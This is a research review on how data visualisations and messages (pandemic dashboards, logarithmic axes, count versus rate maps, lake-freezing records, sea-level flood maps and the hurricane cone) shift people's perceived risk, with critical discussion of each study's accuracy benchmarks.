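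In their other results on fear appeals, describing a threat as more severe had an average advantage of d = 0.23, compared with 0.41 for making people feel more capable of following the advice and 0.40 for telling them that the advice works. Similarly, Sheeran and colleagues found that raising people's sense of risk changes their behaviour more when they also become more confident that they can do something about it. A health department that wants more vaccinations might therefore do better to chart how much the vaccine cuts the risk than to make its infection map redder, although these experiments tested messages in general, not charts.

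Stories have no clear advantage over statistics. Messages that told a story were slightly more persuasive than messages that didn't, but statistical evidence was slightly, though not significantly, more persuasive than narrative evidence. These results are compatible because a story may improve a message that otherwise offers only argument, yet be no more persuasive than good figures.

For environmental dangers, the evidence favours stories more clearly. In their meta-analysis, *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) found that narrative evidence raised people's perceived risk and intention to act, and that video strengthened its effect on perceived risk. The effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on context and was stronger when the figures concerned the audience's own area. Explicit statistics also raised perceived risk and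 intention to act.

This is one of the few pooled results that directly concern perceived risk, but it shows only the direction of the change. Like the shifting map in the county example, a story that raises everyone's estimates would correct people who had underrated the danger and mislead those who had overrated it. A meta-analysis of average perceived risk would count both changes as successes.

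### Charts that try to move people

Data graphics may differ from leaflets because people consult charts partly to learn. In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen (2017) found that, across 623 participants, a chart contributed more to understanding than to persuasion.

Design can change how a chart makes people feel. In *Quantifying Emotional Responses to Immutable Data Characteristics and Designer Choices*, Blair, Wang and Perin (2024) showed people charts of meaningless data and asked how pleasant and how intense their feelings were. Colour had a larger effect than whether the points trended up or down. The researchers had expected grey to be neutral, but people rated it as less pleasant and less intense than the midpoint of the scale. A grey chart may therefore seem slightly gloomy, which makes it an imperfect control in experiments on vividness. The study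 did not measure beliefs, so it cannot show whether these feelings affect judgment.

The most thoroughly tested attempt to make charts more moving is anthropographics, which represent people with human-like figures. For example, 500 small human silhouettes might replace a bar that stands for 500 deaths, in the hope that viewers will feel more compassion. *Human-Looking Data Visualizations Don’t Boost Empathy — Yet* (Gossett, 2021) describes seven experiments on human-rights data by Jeremy Boy and colleagues, who had expected the human-like graphics to help. These graphics and standard charts had very similar effects on empathy and on how much hypothetical money people gave.

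In *Can Anthropographics Promote Prosociality?*, Morais, Jansen and colleagues (2021) then combined several design strategies in one graphic about migrants to make an effect more likely. They compared this graphic, which showed a separate figure for each person, with a simple bar chart. The first of their two experiments was inconclusive. In the second, 786 people divided hypothetical money between two causes. In their analysis, those who saw the human figures gave the migrants 3.4 points more out of 100 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 6.8). This is a d of about 0.14, and the true effect could be close to zero.

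People who saw the figures also felt slightly worse and typically spent at least half a minute longer on the study. The design seems to have held their attention and affected their mood without changing their choices much. It also carried more information than the bar chart, so even the small difference in giving may not come from the human shapes. Morais told Gossett that the effect was smaller than practitioners had expected. A charity that raises money from millions of people might still find a 3.4-point difference worthwhile.

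### Numbing and the identifiable victim

Part of the case for human figures rests on psychic numbing, people's tendency to respond with little additional emotion as the number of victims becomes large. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton coined the term to describe the lack of emotional response to the mass deaths at Hiroshima. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others later studied it in judgments about charity and disaster. People may feel much the same about 200,000 deaths as about 300,000.

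Researchers disagree about what causes numbing. People may be unable to picture so many victims, or they may hold back their compassion because feeling it would be painful and expensive. A vast problem can also make any single donation seem pointless. Whatever the cause, someone who feels no worse about a larger death toll may know exactly how many people died, so a display that overcomes numbing could make people care more without improving their estimates.

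Giving can apparently start to decline with the second victim. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (Lee-Robbins and Adar, 2026) describes an experiment in which people gave most when they learned about one child, Rokia, and less when they learned about Rokia and a boy called Moussa. A related claim, the identifiable-victim effect, is that people give more to a particular person than to anonymous victims. In a 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, adding statistics to one child's story reduced donations almost to the level that statistics alone produced.

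The effect looks much smaller when researchers pool the evidence. Across 41 comparisons, O'Keefe and Hoeken found an average advantage for identifiable victims of only d = 0.10, and the range of effects expected in a new study extends well below zero. Citing Maier, Wong and Feldman's 2023 replication of the 2007 work, Lee-Robbins and Adar note that people may respond differently when the donation is hypothetical. This matters because Small and her colleagues used real money, while Boy's and Morais's studies of human figures did not.

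Lee-Robbins and Adar showed each of 460 people one of three videos, all about five and a half minutes long, on hunger and displacement in Somalia. One used photographs and stories of individual Somalis, another used charts and statistics, and the third alternated between the two. Afterwards, viewers could donate any part of a $2 bonus.

| Video | Viewers | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 150 | $1.02 |
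| Data | 158 | $0.86 |
| Stories and data | 152 | $0.75 |

The researchers expected the mixed video to fall between the others, as combined appeals had in earlier work. It raised about a quarter less than the stories did, and this was the only statistically significant difference. The experiment therefore does not show that stories work better than data, or that a mixture works worse than data alone. The final sample was also smaller than the planned 528 people, because the researchers excluded participants who gave poor answers or finished unusually quickly or slowly.

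Feelings explain only part of the pattern. Viewers of the stories were more upset than viewers of the data (3.4 versus 3.1 on a five-point scale), and people who were more upset gave more. But the type of video had no significant effect on sympathy, closeness or a sense of moral responsibility. After the researchers adjusted for how upset people were, the mixed video still raised $0.26 less than the stories. They suspect that the mixed video felt like several messages at once because it repeatedly switched between people and charts.

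A closer blend that keeps the total and the individuals in a single picture might work better. Chauvergne, Hachet and colleagues (2026), in *From Statistics to Individuals*, built a virtual-reality display that opens as a bar chart of women killed in suspected femicides in France in 2022. As the viewer zooms in, each bar breaks into squares and then into life-size figures. The viewer can walk among the figures and read about each woman. But the user study was qualitative, so it cannot show how much the design changes giving or judgment.

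Lee-Robbins and Adar used ordinary charts, so their experiment provides little evidence about vivid ones. They also did not test what viewers had learned. Across the three videos, viewers' ratings of their own knowledge of Somalia rose from 1.4 to 2.3 on a five-point scale, but the researchers did not ask them how many Somalis were short of food. Viewers of the data video might have answered more accurately than viewers who had donated more after watching the stories.

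## What did pandemic maps, charts and dashboards do to perceived risk?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people around the world used charts of infections and deaths to judge their own risk. Researchers could therefore test displays the public was actually using, and some asked viewers questions with correct answers. Most of these experiments varied what a chart counted or how its axis was scaled, but not colour, pictures or personal stories, so they provide much more evidence about scales and denominators than about emotion.

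### Running totals and weekly deaths

A chart of deaths can show the running total or the weekly count. The running total can only rise or level off, while the weekly count can also fall.

In October 2020, Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues showed 1,200 Californians the same data on COVID-19 deaths in their state (*Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, 2022). Half saw a running total and half saw weekly deaths. Most of the charts added a two-week forecast. Before and after studying the chart for at least 90 seconds, each person answered four questions on seven-point scales, for themselves, for a healthy 22-year-old and for a healthy 78-year-old. Two questions were about the chance of meeting an infected person or catching the virus in the next two weeks, and two were about how ill the person would become if infected.

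People who saw the running total raised their ratings by 0.34 points (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.46), while people who saw weekly deaths barely changed theirs (−0.06, interval −0.18 to 0.06). The 0.34 is a model estimate, and the raw averages moved less. Across both kinds of chart, the average rating rose by less than a tenth of a point, on a scale where individual ratings had a standard deviation of nearly 2.

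California's weekly deaths were falling that October, so the weekly charts sloped down while the running totals sloped up, as they always do until deaths stop. Viewers might have been responding to the type of axis or just to the direction of the line.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers ran a second experiment in December with 675 Californians and 675 New Yorkers. By then the running-total and weekly lines were both rising steeply in California and fairly flat in New York. If running totals are alarming in themselves, they should have raised ratings more than weekly charts in both states. If direction matters, both charts should have raised ratings in California and had little effect in New York.

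The results mostly fit the second account. The weekly chart, which had no effect in October, raised Californians' ratings by 0.22, and the running total's effect was not detectably different. New York's weekly chart had no effect (−0.02), but its running total raised ratings by 0.17, even though that line was the flattest of the four, at 21 degrees against 34 for the state's weekly chart. The two New York results did not differ significantly, so the gap between them may be noise. The researchers couldn't assign people to a state at random, and the two states had been through different epidemics.

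The design of the forecast also affected ratings. In December, Californians who saw six separate forecast lines raised their ratings by 0.41 points, compared with an average of about 0.23 for the other designs. In October, a weekly chart with a band marking a 50% confidence interval lowered ratings by 0.22 points, some weeks before Californian deaths began to climb steeply.

None of these ratings could be checked against a correct answer. Padilla and colleagues chose rating scales because many people struggle with probabilities, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell which chart made judgments more accurate. A count of deaths over time has little bearing on how ill a particular 22-year-old would become, so some of the change in answers to those two questions probably reflected a general change in alarm.

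### New cases and active cases

A weekly chart can also mislead people about how many others are currently infected. Harman, Weinhardt and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting time-series COVID data*, compare an epidemic to a bathtub. New cases are the water from the tap, recoveries and deaths are the water going down the drain, and active cases are the water in the tub. Suppose 1,000 people fall ill one week, and the next week 900 fall ill and 600 recover. Active cases rise by 300 that second week, even though new cases fall by 100.

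In one experiment, 551 students in Louisiana and Calgary followed a simulated outbreak through nine weekly updates and rated their concern about catching the virus from 1 to 5 after each one. New cases peaked in week 3 and active cases in week 4. Among students who saw only new and resolved cases, average concern fell from 3.88 in week 3 to 3.14 in week 4 (d = 0.71), and more than 60% of them lowered their rating.

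Students' concern still fell when they were given the missing number of active cases. It fell by 0.59 points when the researchers printed the number above the chart, and by 0.44 when they put a second chart of active cases beside the first. Concern barely changed, from 4.03 to 4.00, in only one version, which listed the figures and drew new, resolved and active cases on the same axes, with the line for active cases far above the other two.

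The researchers treated active cases as the measure of actual risk. By that measure, concern should have risen between weeks 3 and 4. The combined chart kept concern from falling but did not make it rise.

That standard is open to question, however. The number of new cases shows how many people recently caught the virus, which is close to what someone afraid of catching it wants to know. Many people counted as active cases will be at home or past their most infectious days. A student whose concern fell along with new cases was therefore perhaps not making a mistake. Thinking that the total number of infected people was also falling would have been a mistake, but the researchers did not ask about that.

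### Linear and logarithmic axes

Equal distances on a linear axis represent equal numbers of deaths, while on a logarithmic axis they represent equal multiples, so 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000. A logarithmic axis shows steady exponential growth as a straight line and a slowdown as a bend, which is why epidemiologists like the format and several newspapers adopted it in 2020.

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 American adults a chart of the country's deaths up to 18 April 2020, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. The researchers asked in which of two recent weeks deaths had risen more, and how many people would have died by 25 April. They could check both answers against recorded deaths.

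*The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), the team's own summary, reports that 84% of the group shown a linear graph picked the right week, compared with 41% of the group shown a logarithmic one, which is worse than chance. Both groups were about equally confident. Deaths rose from 39,014 on the day the experiment began to 54,256 a week later. The linear group's average forecast was 63,429, which was 17% too high, and the logarithmic group's was 71,250, which was 31% too high. About 41% of the linear group gave a forecast within the range that the researchers' statistical model considered likely, compared with about 30% of the logarithmic group.

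The group shown the logarithmic chart expected more deaths but was, if anything, less worried. The researchers suggest that the curve looked as if it was flattening, which reassured people, while the large numbers at the top of the axis raised their forecasts. But the difference in worry was not statistically significant (p = .08) until the researchers adjusted for other answers (p = .04). The differences in support for closing businesses or wearing masks also appeared only after adjustment. The adjusted results are hard to interpret because some of the adjustments were for how well people had understood the chart, which the axis had affected.

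Other researchers got different answers about attitudes. Ryan and Evers (2020), in *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, found that logarithmic charts made people less accurate about growth, less inclined to see the virus as dangerous and less willing to act against it. But in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) showed 2,500 Canadians a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart in early April 2020, and the three groups barely differed in their support for staying at home or their guesses about when people would return to work. More than half gave confinement the maximum score of 10, which left little room for a chart to raise support. The researchers add that Canadians had probably already seen many charts of both types.

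Logarithmic axes may still be better for some questions. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, people predicted fast growth more successfully when the axis was logarithmic, at least for growth rates of around 31%. If cases have been growing by 31% a day and now stand at 1,000, they rose by about 240 yesterday. Someone who extends that rise in a straight line for a week will expect about 2,700 cases, but if the growth rate holds, there will be about 6,600. On a logarithmic axis, extending the line straight gives the right answer, if the reader can convert the position back into a number.

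American deaths grew by only about 5% a day in the week that Romano and colleagues asked about, so a straight line on a linear axis approximated the count well. Their logarithmic chart was also hard to read because, as a reader pointed out in a comment on their summary, it had no marked values between 10,000 and 100,000, where all the relevant numbers lay. A later experiment, *Is my visualization better than yours?*, used small tick marks between the labels and described them as especially important on the logarithmic chart.

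### Counts and rates on maps

A map of case counts mostly shows where people live. In spring 2020 Georgia's health department coloured each county by its number of cases, which made the Atlanta area dark and almost everywhere else pale. The case rate per 100,000 people was higher in much of rural Georgia than in Atlanta. The department later added a link to a map of rates but kept the counts on its dashboard.

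Engel, Rodden and Tabellini (2022), in *Policies to influence perceptions about COVID-19 risk*, tested the count and rate maps in June 2020 on 1,751 Georgians, two-thirds of whom had already consulted the department's maps. They asked whether the virus was mostly an urban problem, mostly a rural one or both. Of those who saw the count map, 53.2% called it mostly or somewhat more urban, compared with 44.5% of those who saw the rate map. Infection rates contradicted that belief, so by this rough benchmark the rate map made people's answers more accurate. However, more than two in five of those who saw the rate map still held the belief.

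People who saw the rate map were also more worried about the spread of infection in Georgia, by over half a point on a ten-point scale. That is about as large as the gap between women and men. The map did not affect worry about catching the virus themselves among people in the Atlanta area or in the one other county that the count map had shaded darker than its lightest category. Elsewhere, it raised that worry by a little under half a point.

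This looks more like the sorting map in the county example than the shifting one, because worry about local danger rose only where the count map had understated that danger. General alarm would presumably have raised worry in Atlanta too. But the sorting was incomplete. Among people who saw the rate map, rural residents were not quite as worried as Atlantans, even though many of them lived in places with higher rates.

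The denominator may not explain the whole difference between the maps. The count map used classes of equal width, which put nearly all counties in the lowest class, while the rate map used uneven classes. A count map with better-chosen classes might have narrowed the difference.

The effects were smaller on questions about action than on questions about beliefs. The rate map shifted an index of support for reopening businesses cautiously by about a tenth of a standard deviation, with most of the shift coming from Republicans. It had no detectable effect on the precautions that people considered important, such as wearing masks or limiting trips to the store.

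Both of Engel's groups saw a map, but Thorpe, Scherer and colleagues (2021) included a group who saw none. For *Exposure to Common Geographic COVID-19 Prevalence Maps and Public Knowledge, Risk Perceptions*, they recruited 2,676 American adults in May 2020 and showed the rest one of six maps publicly available online, from publishers including *The New York Times* and Johns Hopkins University. They then tested everyone's knowledge of total cases and cases per head across the country, with scores from 0 to 1. People who had seen a map could look back at it while answering.

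| Average score | No map | Maps of total cases | Maps of cases per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of total cases (0–1) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Knowledge of cases per head (0–1) | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Perceived personal risk (1–7) | 3.83 | 3.81 | 3.75 |
| Outlook for the next two weeks (1 = much worse, 7 = much better) | 3.77 | 4.03 | 3.99 |

Taken together, people who saw maps knew less about total cases than people who saw none, by 0.55 to 0.60. The table shows that this deficit came from maps of rates, which taught people about rates but misled them about totals, perhaps because they used a map of rates to answer a question about totals. People who saw a map of totals were no better informed than people who saw no map, presumably because they had already heard the totals on the news.

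People who saw a map were also slightly more optimistic about the following two weeks, by 0.25 points (d of about 0.15). They felt no more or less at risk themselves, and were no more willing to follow health guidelines. According to University of Utah Health's *Most COVID-19 Maps Fail to Improve Public Understanding of Pandemic* (2021), the team had hoped that seeing how common the disease was would inspire people to help prevent its spread. Average willingness was already 86 out of 100, so again it had little room to rise. The researchers excluded 2,062 respondents who did not finish, rushed or would not promise careful answers, so the rest were probably more conscientious than most viewers of a news site.

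### Stories and step-by-step graphics

None of these researchers changed the emotional tone of a display while keeping its numbers and scale fixed. Thorpe's experiment came closest, comparing shaded maps, one of which ran from pale orange to red, with bubble maps. Perceived personal risk was almost the same for both, at 3.81 and 3.75, but the maps differed in many ways besides colour.

Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative visualizations*, came closer to separating emotion from data. On 25 November 2020, the day before Thanksgiving, they recruited 1,592 Americans and analysed the 532 who planned to eat with people from outside their home. One group saw a bar chart showing a 40% chance that at least one of ten diners would have COVID-19 if 4% of the community did. A second group read an upsetting account of someone who had caught the virus at a family dinner. A third saw the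 bar chart with a paragraph of the story. The fourth saw a narrative graphic, a sequence of icon pictures explaining step by step where the 40% came from, with no emotional story.

Before and after, everyone estimated the chance that someone at such a table was infected, from 0 to 100%, and rated their concern from 0 to 100.

| What people saw | People | Change in estimated chance | Change in concern |
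|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 131 | +8.1 | −4.8 |
| Bar chart and story | 150 | +6.4 | +0.6 |
| Story | 135 | +13.3 | +4.0 |
| Step-by-step graphic | 116 | +14.0 | +1.2 |

People who saw only the bar chart raised their estimate of the danger but became less concerned about it. In the other three groups concern held steady or rose, so the narrative graphic offset the fall without appealing to emotion. The story raised concern most, but the four groups' final estimates did not differ significantly after the researchers adjusted for initial estimates. The theory of risk as feelings roughly predicts this, since the story affected people's worry more clearly than their estimates.

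The evidence is fragile, though. The researchers ran 20 tests and set a strict significance threshold to account for this, and the narrative graphic's advantage over the bar chart (p = .009) did not meet that threshold. They also give conflicting accounts of whether people who read only the story had seen the 40% figure. Four weeks later the groups no longer differed in concern, and they had been equally likely to change their Thanksgiving plans.

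A second experiment, in early 2022, did not reproduce the fall, and no group's concern changed significantly. It used an imaginary disease, replaced the bar chart with icons and included people who would have stayed at home anyway. People who saw the step-by-step graphic rated their understanding about 12 points higher out of 100 than people who saw only the icons, and they trusted the data more. The researchers estimated that these gains raised concern by less than one point.

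Fansher and colleagues' benchmark was slightly wrong. If each of ten people independently has a 4% chance of being infected, the chance that none of them is infected is 0.96 to the tenth power, or about 66%, so the chance of at least one infection is about 34%. The makers of an interactive COVID-19 event-risk website used the same formula. Multiplying 4% by ten gives 40%, which is too high.

The error matters because people started near the right answer, 34%. The published regression implies that the groups' average estimates were between 27% and 32% at the start and between 37% and 42% afterwards. They moved towards the number in the chart, but on average they ended at least as far above 34% as they had started below it. Individual estimates may still have become more accurate if people with extreme guesses moved towards the middle. The researchers reported how many people raised their estimates,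 which does not show whether individual accuracy improved.

### Lessons from 111 dashboards

Designers in 2020 had to build COVID-19 dashboards before experiments could guide them. Clarkson (2023), in *Web-Based COVID-19 Dashboards and Trackers in the United States*, reviewed 111 of their websites, returning to them three times up to June 2022. Clarkson, an information designer, did not interview the sites' makers or test viewers, so the review's recommendations are professional judgments.

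Several recommendations agree with the experiments. Clarkson favours rates over counts and notes that Florida's home page mapped raw counts by county above a warning that readers could not use the map to compare counties. Linear axes should be the default, with logarithmic ones as an option for advanced users.

The advice on running totals is harder to reconcile with the evidence. Clarkson considers them of limited use because they hide trends, such as the drop in Colorado's new cases in June 2020. But Padilla and colleagues found that running totals were the most reliable way to make people feel at risk, and Harman and colleagues worry that people relax too early when new cases fall. A health department might therefore use running totals to encourage caution, but should not use them to show whether things are getting better. Clarkson's one exception is running totals of vaccinated people,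 which might persuade others to get vaccinated.

Some of the faults Clarkson found were unrelated to the choice of measure. Colorado's chart of daily deaths spiked on 24 April 2020 because the state had begun to include probable deaths. In early 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention shaded the area under a small line chart of recent cases but did not start the shading at zero, so cases seemed to have almost disappeared.

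In August 2020, a Michigan site's map of case rates sorted the state's counties into several colours. The rates were cumulative and the classes stayed the same, so by March 2021 every county was in the top class and had the same colour. Such a map can still look alarming, but readers can't use it to tell which counties are safer. Redrawing the classes would restore the differences, though Clarkson warns that occasional visitors might mistake the new colours for a change in the epidemic.

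## Do climate maps and graphics raise concern or lower it?

Climate displays can raise or lower concern, and how alarming a display looks is a poor predictor of which it will do. Records of whether a lake froze each winter made climate change seem more damaging than temperature curves did. Maps that showed their own streets under the sea made coastal residents less worried. As with the pandemic charts, researchers seldom asked questions with correct answers, so readers often have to judge from the design whether a change in concern brought people closer to the evidence.

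### Frozen lakes and rising temperatures

Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, used to freeze hard enough for skating and hockey, but it had not done so for several years when Grace Liu, then an undergraduate, searched newspaper archives and talked to long-term residents. She found that skating had declined steeply over a century and that people felt the loss. Her research group wondered whether binary (yes-or-no) data would make slow warming easier to notice.

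Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, told Americans about an invented town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the lake. Some participants saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen in each of those winters. The researchers generated the two records to have matching correlations. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how much climate change had affected the town, and how much its temperature and the freezing of its lake had changed.

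Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change higher than those who saw the temperature curve (d = 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). For an invented town, the average ratings were 7.5 with the lake record and 6.6 with the temperature curve, according to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, a summary of the paper. When the researchers used real records from five lakes in the Northern Hemisphere, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7.

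Liu and her colleagues think the lake record creates an illusion of sudden change. They asked about 400 more people whether they noticed a shift in the pattern, and 73% of those who saw the lake record said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The lake group also agreed more closely about the year. In both groups, people who noticed a shift rated the impact higher. This fits their explanation, but people who already think the damage is severe may also be more likely to notice a shift.

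A gradual trend can easily look like an abrupt change. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the average winter temperature is below 0°C. The expected average rises steadily from −3°C to 1°C over 80 years, and individual winters vary around it with a standard deviation of 2°C. The chance of freezing is 93% at the start, 69% halfway through and 31% at the end. No single winter marks the change, but a graph of which winters froze has an almost unbroken run of frozen winters at one end and mostly open water at the other, so viewers look for a point where the lake switched.

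### Does the lake record correct people or mislead them?

People who saw the lake record also judged that the temperature had risen more than people who saw the temperature curve did, although they had seen no temperatures. The two trends matched, so one group may have misjudged the change, but a rating from 1 to 10 has no correct value that would show which.

The lake group may also have been partly right for a statistical reason. Reducing winter temperatures to "frozen" or "not frozen" discards information, which weakens their correlation with time by about a fifth if roughly half the winters are frozen. If both invented records had the same correlation with the calendar year, the climate behind the lake record must therefore have warmed more, relative to the variation between winters. This cannot fully explain the result, because the lake record also made warming seem greater in the experiment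 with real data, where the lakes and the temperatures came from the same places.

Seeing a sudden shift in a gradual trend is more clearly a mistake. More than half of the people who saw the temperature curve made this mistake, and the lake record made it more common.

The researchers defend the display in *Informing the Boiling Frog*. They argue that people reset their idea of normal weather every few years and so underestimate slow change, and that a more noticeable graph could offset this. They also point out that the display doesn't require selecting or distorting data, since both graphs accurately report equivalent trends. Another point in their favour is that the lake record shows something residents care about. A family that wants to skate needs to know whether the lake will freeze, and the average temperature is only a clue.

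This is a reasonable case for a town that is losing its ice, but it assumes that people who see a temperature curve underrate the impact, and the experiments had no benchmark for testing that. The result also depends on where the threshold falls. If a colder town warmed by the same 4°C, from −15°C to −11°C, its lake would still freeze practically every winter, and a yes-or-no graph would show no change. Publishing lake records only from towns near the threshold would make such losses look more typical than they are, even if the data were true.

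The researchers suggest similar graphics for white Christmases, severe droughts and summers disrupted by wildfire smoke. Some of these require the designer to choose a cut-off. Raising the cut-off for a severe drought, for example, may move the apparent break by a decade.

### Warming stripes

The climate scientist Ed Hawkins at the University of Reading created the best-known graphic of this general kind, the warming stripes. Each vertical stripe represents one year, blue if it was cooler than a long-term average and red if it was warmer, with no numbers. Dubey, one of the lake researchers, describes the stripes as a kind of binary framing in *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home*. The lake researchers did not test the stripes, so any claim that the stripes produce the same illusion is a guess.

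The guess is plausible, since viewers may look for a boundary in a picture that goes from mostly blue to mostly red. But the stripes differ from the lake record in two ways that matter for accuracy. They use shades as well as two colours, which preserves some of the gradual trend. They also lack a scale, so a viewer could correctly conclude that the world has warmed but could not tell whether the darkest red means one degree of warming or five.

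Dubey also mentions a study in which highlighting rising temperatures in red increased support for climate action among liberal viewers. That study comes closer to testing alarming colour than the lake experiments do. However, support for action is not an estimate of risk, and the effect may have depended on viewers already being inclined to agree.

### Flood maps that lowered concern

Governments and charities publish interactive maps of the land that rising seas would cover, hoping people will worry more once they see their own neighbourhood. Matto Mildenberger, Mark Lubell and Michelle Hummel tested this idea in 2019 on 2,201 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area, showing a randomly chosen group a map of flooding in their own postal area after one metre of sea-level rise. The 2035 Initiative's *Top-down maps of sea-level rise can undermine public concern* reports that the map made people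 less concerned.

Concern fell mostly among people who already accepted climate science. It fell less in areas facing extreme flooding, but many residents of areas with some projected flooding also became less concerned. Their willingness to pay for adaptation did not fall.

A map of a whole postal area leaves people unsure whether their own house would flood. In the 2024 follow-up, *Sea-level rise maps can decrease risk perceptions in coastal communities*, Mildenberger, Marlon and colleagues recruited people who lived near the projected 2100 flood boundary in California, Florida, Virginia and New Jersey. Some saw an aerial map with their own address marked on it, and others saw no map. In a separate test, they told some Californians how much flooded roads would lengthen their commutes, by up to 20 minutes in some neighbourhoods. Everyone rated how much sea-level rise would harm them on a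 four-point scale from "not at all" to "a great deal".

| Who was asked | What they saw | Change in perceived harm (points) | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People living just outside the flood zone | Map | −0.50 | −0.58 |
| People living inside the flood zone | Map | −0.33 | −0.37 |
| Californians | Longer commutes | +0.23 | +0.22 |

The maps did not significantly change how much harm respondents expected for their community, distant groups or future generations. Information about commutes led respondents to expect more harm to both themselves and distant groups.

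Ferrer-Lozano, Loo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sea-Level Rise Maps Backfire?*, reanalysed the answers of 680 Californians among the 1,243 people in the map experiment. The map lowered perceived harm by 0.25 points (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.40). They caution that only about 3% of invited households responded and that people spent a median of 33 seconds on the map. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair among those who answered, but residents who ignore letters about sea-level rise might react differently.

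Neither experiment compared a vivid map with a plain one. The control groups saw no flood information, so the projections themselves could have lowered concern, and a table of projections by address might have had the same effect.

### Why the maps reassured people

Relief probably explains some of the fall in concern. Residents who feared losing their homes to the sea have good reason to worry less when a map shows the flooding stopping two streets away, and people just outside the flood zone did have the largest fall. Relief is a less plausible explanation for the fall among people who saw their own address under water, unless they had imagined something worse. Ferrer-Lozano and colleagues found no sharp change in the map's effect at the boundary, where relief should begin. In their California data, concern outside the zone held steady or rose, though some of the groups in that comparison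 may have had as few as 15 people.

The date on the map may also matter. The projections were for 2100, when a resident aged 40 at the time of the survey would be 120. Asked how much sea-level rise will harm them personally, that resident could reasonably answer "only a little", although their house might lose value much sooner. The lower rating, which the researchers call a backfire, may therefore have been more accurate for some residents. Asking whether the house would flood by 2100 would have shown whether people understood the map, regardless of how they felt about it. The date cannot be the whole explanation, because the commuting information referred to roughly the same year and raised concern.

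People might also resist a message they find threatening. Mildenberger called the result a backlash in Coast Reporter's *Are sea level rise maps sinking people's belief in climate change?*, and 19% of the people who saw the map found it not very credible or not credible at all. In a survey of over 1,000 South Florida residents described by PreventionWeb, Republicans reacted most negatively to flood maps. The maps did not change residents' beliefs about whether their own homes could flood. The Bay Area results are evidence against this explanation, though, because the people who became less concerned there were mainly those who accepted the science. In the follow-up, residents inside the flood zone also became more supportive of expanding flood insurance after seeing the map, which would be odd if they had rejected it.

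Mildenberger and his colleagues suggested in 2019 that an aerial map draws attention to private property and away from shared losses such as roads and the local economy. This explanation fits the commuting result better than the others do. Someone whose house is safe, or won't flood until long after they have sold it, may still drive along the shore every morning. But the two treatments differed in more than their subject, so the experiment doesn't show that a map of flooded roads would raise concern.

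The shaded area is also less certain than it looks. A 2026 review of 385 coastal hazard studies, summarised in ICCI's *Aligning Sea-Level and Elevation Data Reveals Greater Global Exposure to Sea-Level Rise* (2026), found that over 99% had not combined sea level and land height data adequately. Measured coastal sea level averaged about 0.25 metres higher than the values commonly used in risk estimates. The largest errors were in the Global South, so this may not affect American maps much, but relief at living two streets outside a boundary is justified only if the boundary is accurate.

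### When flood maps raise concern

By contrast, Retchless (2017), in *Understanding Local Sea Level Rise Risk Perceptions and the Power of Maps*, found that college students rated the risk of sea-level rise higher after exploring an interactive map of it in Sarasota, Florida. The increase was larger among students who lived far from Sarasota than among those nearby. It was also larger among students who had been doubtful or cautious about climate change than among those who had been alarmed or disengaged.

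The conflict with the Mildenberger experiments may be smaller than it looks. Students who lived far from Sarasota saw water spreading over other people's homes, while the coastal residents rated harm to themselves. A before-and-after comparison is also weaker evidence than random assignment, because people may guess what the researchers hope to find and adjust their second answer. The studies also differed in interactivity, but neither isolated its effect.

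Maps can also improve knowledge without adding dread. Houston, Cheung and colleagues (2019), in *The Influence of Hazard Maps and Trust of Flood Controls*, surveyed 201 residents of Newport Beach, California, many of whom lived behind ageing seawalls. Before seeing a map, some groups rated themselves better informed than others about which areas could flood, and viewing a map removed those differences. People who saw a detailed map with flood depths rated their awareness higher than people who saw the coarser federal map. Both results come from people's ratings of their own knowledge rather than from tests.

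Residents who trusted the seawalls said they knew more about where floods could happen but felt less dread. The researchers suspect these residents had grown confident in the defences after watching them work. That confidence is justified if the walls hold, but the city expected the sea to overtop them more often.

### The hurricane cone

Readers also misjudge the edge of the shaded area on the most familiar American storm graphic, the "cone of uncertainty", which the National Hurricane Center has published since 2002. The cone shows where the centre of a storm will probably travel. Forecasters set its width from their errors over the previous five years, so that the centre has about a two-thirds chance of staying inside. The cone widens because forecasts are less certain further ahead. It does not show how large the storm is.

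Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, tested how 179 students at the University of Utah read hurricane forecasts. Some saw the forecast cone, and others saw an ensemble display, which draws many possible storm tracks as separate lines. Seventy per cent of those who saw the cone agreed that the display showed the hurricane growing over time, compared with 39% of those who saw the tracks (d = 0.66). The students also estimated either how large or how strong the storm would be when it reached an oil rig. At the centre of the forecast, those who saw the cone gave higher estimates than those who saw the tracks, by 0.69 steps on a nine-step scale for size and 0.85 steps for wind speed.

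Unlike most of the changes in concern above, this error can be checked against a correct answer, and it can be explained without emotion. The researchers ran a computer model of visual attention, which picked out the cone's border and centre line as its most eye-catching features, and a widening border looks like a widening storm. The error probably makes people inland expect a stronger hurricane than forecasters do. But the same border can reassure people who live just outside it, even though the storm's centre has a one-in-three chance of leaving the cone and a hurricane can do damage far from its centre.

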